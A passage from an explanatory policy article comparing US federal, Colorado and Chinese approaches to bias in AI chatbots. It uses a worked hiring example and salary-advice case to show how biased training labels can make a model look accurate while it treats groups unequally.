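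The best argument for the federal approach is that developers can build contested opinions into a tool without telling anyone. Google did this with Gemini's pictures of people, and users who asked for historical scenes had not agreed to it. A government that relies on a chatbot for facts has good reason to refuse such adjustments. Another presidential order, signed the same day as the memorandum, applied this argument to Colorado, saying that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

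Supporters of Colorado's approach can reply that most bias is unintentional, and that leaving a model's learned biases alone doesn't make it neutral. For example, a chatbot might suggest lower salaries to women because people used to pay women less. It could pass the federal test of neutrality because nobody encoded the bias intentionally, but the women would lose as much money as if someone had.

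The earlier shortlist of job applicants shows where the two sides disagree. The model selected 80% of the people labelled "qualified" in each group, but a smaller share of group B overall, because only 300 people in group B had that label. Someone who cares most about accuracy will see nothing to correct.

But that conclusion depends on the labels. Suppose past managers wrongly marked another 100 people in group B as unqualified, and the model selects only 10% of them, the same rate as for others with that label. It then selects 250 of the 400 people in group B who are actually qualified, or 62.5%, compared with 80% in group A. The model looks accurate only because the records used to judge it are biased too. Colorado's Act also covered only unlawful differences and didn't require companies to select equal shares of each group, so the claim that it would force models to give false results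 was overstated.

In many cases the two approaches don't conflict. If two people describe the same job and ask what salary to request, a truthful and neutral chatbot should give them the same answer whatever their names are. Correcting a gap there makes the model both fairer and more accurate. The approaches conflict when a developer changes a model to make its results more equal than its data suggest they should be, because people disagree about whether that removes a distortion or adds one.

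Developers may still feel that different governments' demands conflict. One of the optional questions in M-26-04 is about changes a seller made to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal one. That includes the EU and, going by its wording, Colorado. The Office of Management and Budget doesn't forbid such changes, but a developer that had reduced a bias to satisfy European regulators might worry about how a US agency would interpret its answer. The memorandum also sets no numerical limit on slant, so each agency has to judge how much is too much.

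### China's rules for public chatbots

In China, the government decides what counts as bias and applies its rules directly to ordinary chatbots. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. A company must take effective steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, when it trains a model and when it runs the service. It must also provide a channel for complaints. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop producing that content, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

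On paper, these duties go further than the EU's for an ordinary chatbot, because the developer has to act against discrimination even when the chatbot isn't used for hiring. But the same article requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that threatens state power. A company could therefore break the law by making its chatbot politically even-handed in the sense that Anthropic and OpenAI use. The measures also don't require the company to tell users about biases it has measured.

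China's rules may not do much about small statistical biases either. Technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 list discrimination among the risks to test for, and set a minimum of 90% for the share of sampled answers that human reviewers find acceptable. Reviewers who read answers one at a time would miss a small gap in salary advice, as would the live classifiers described earlier.
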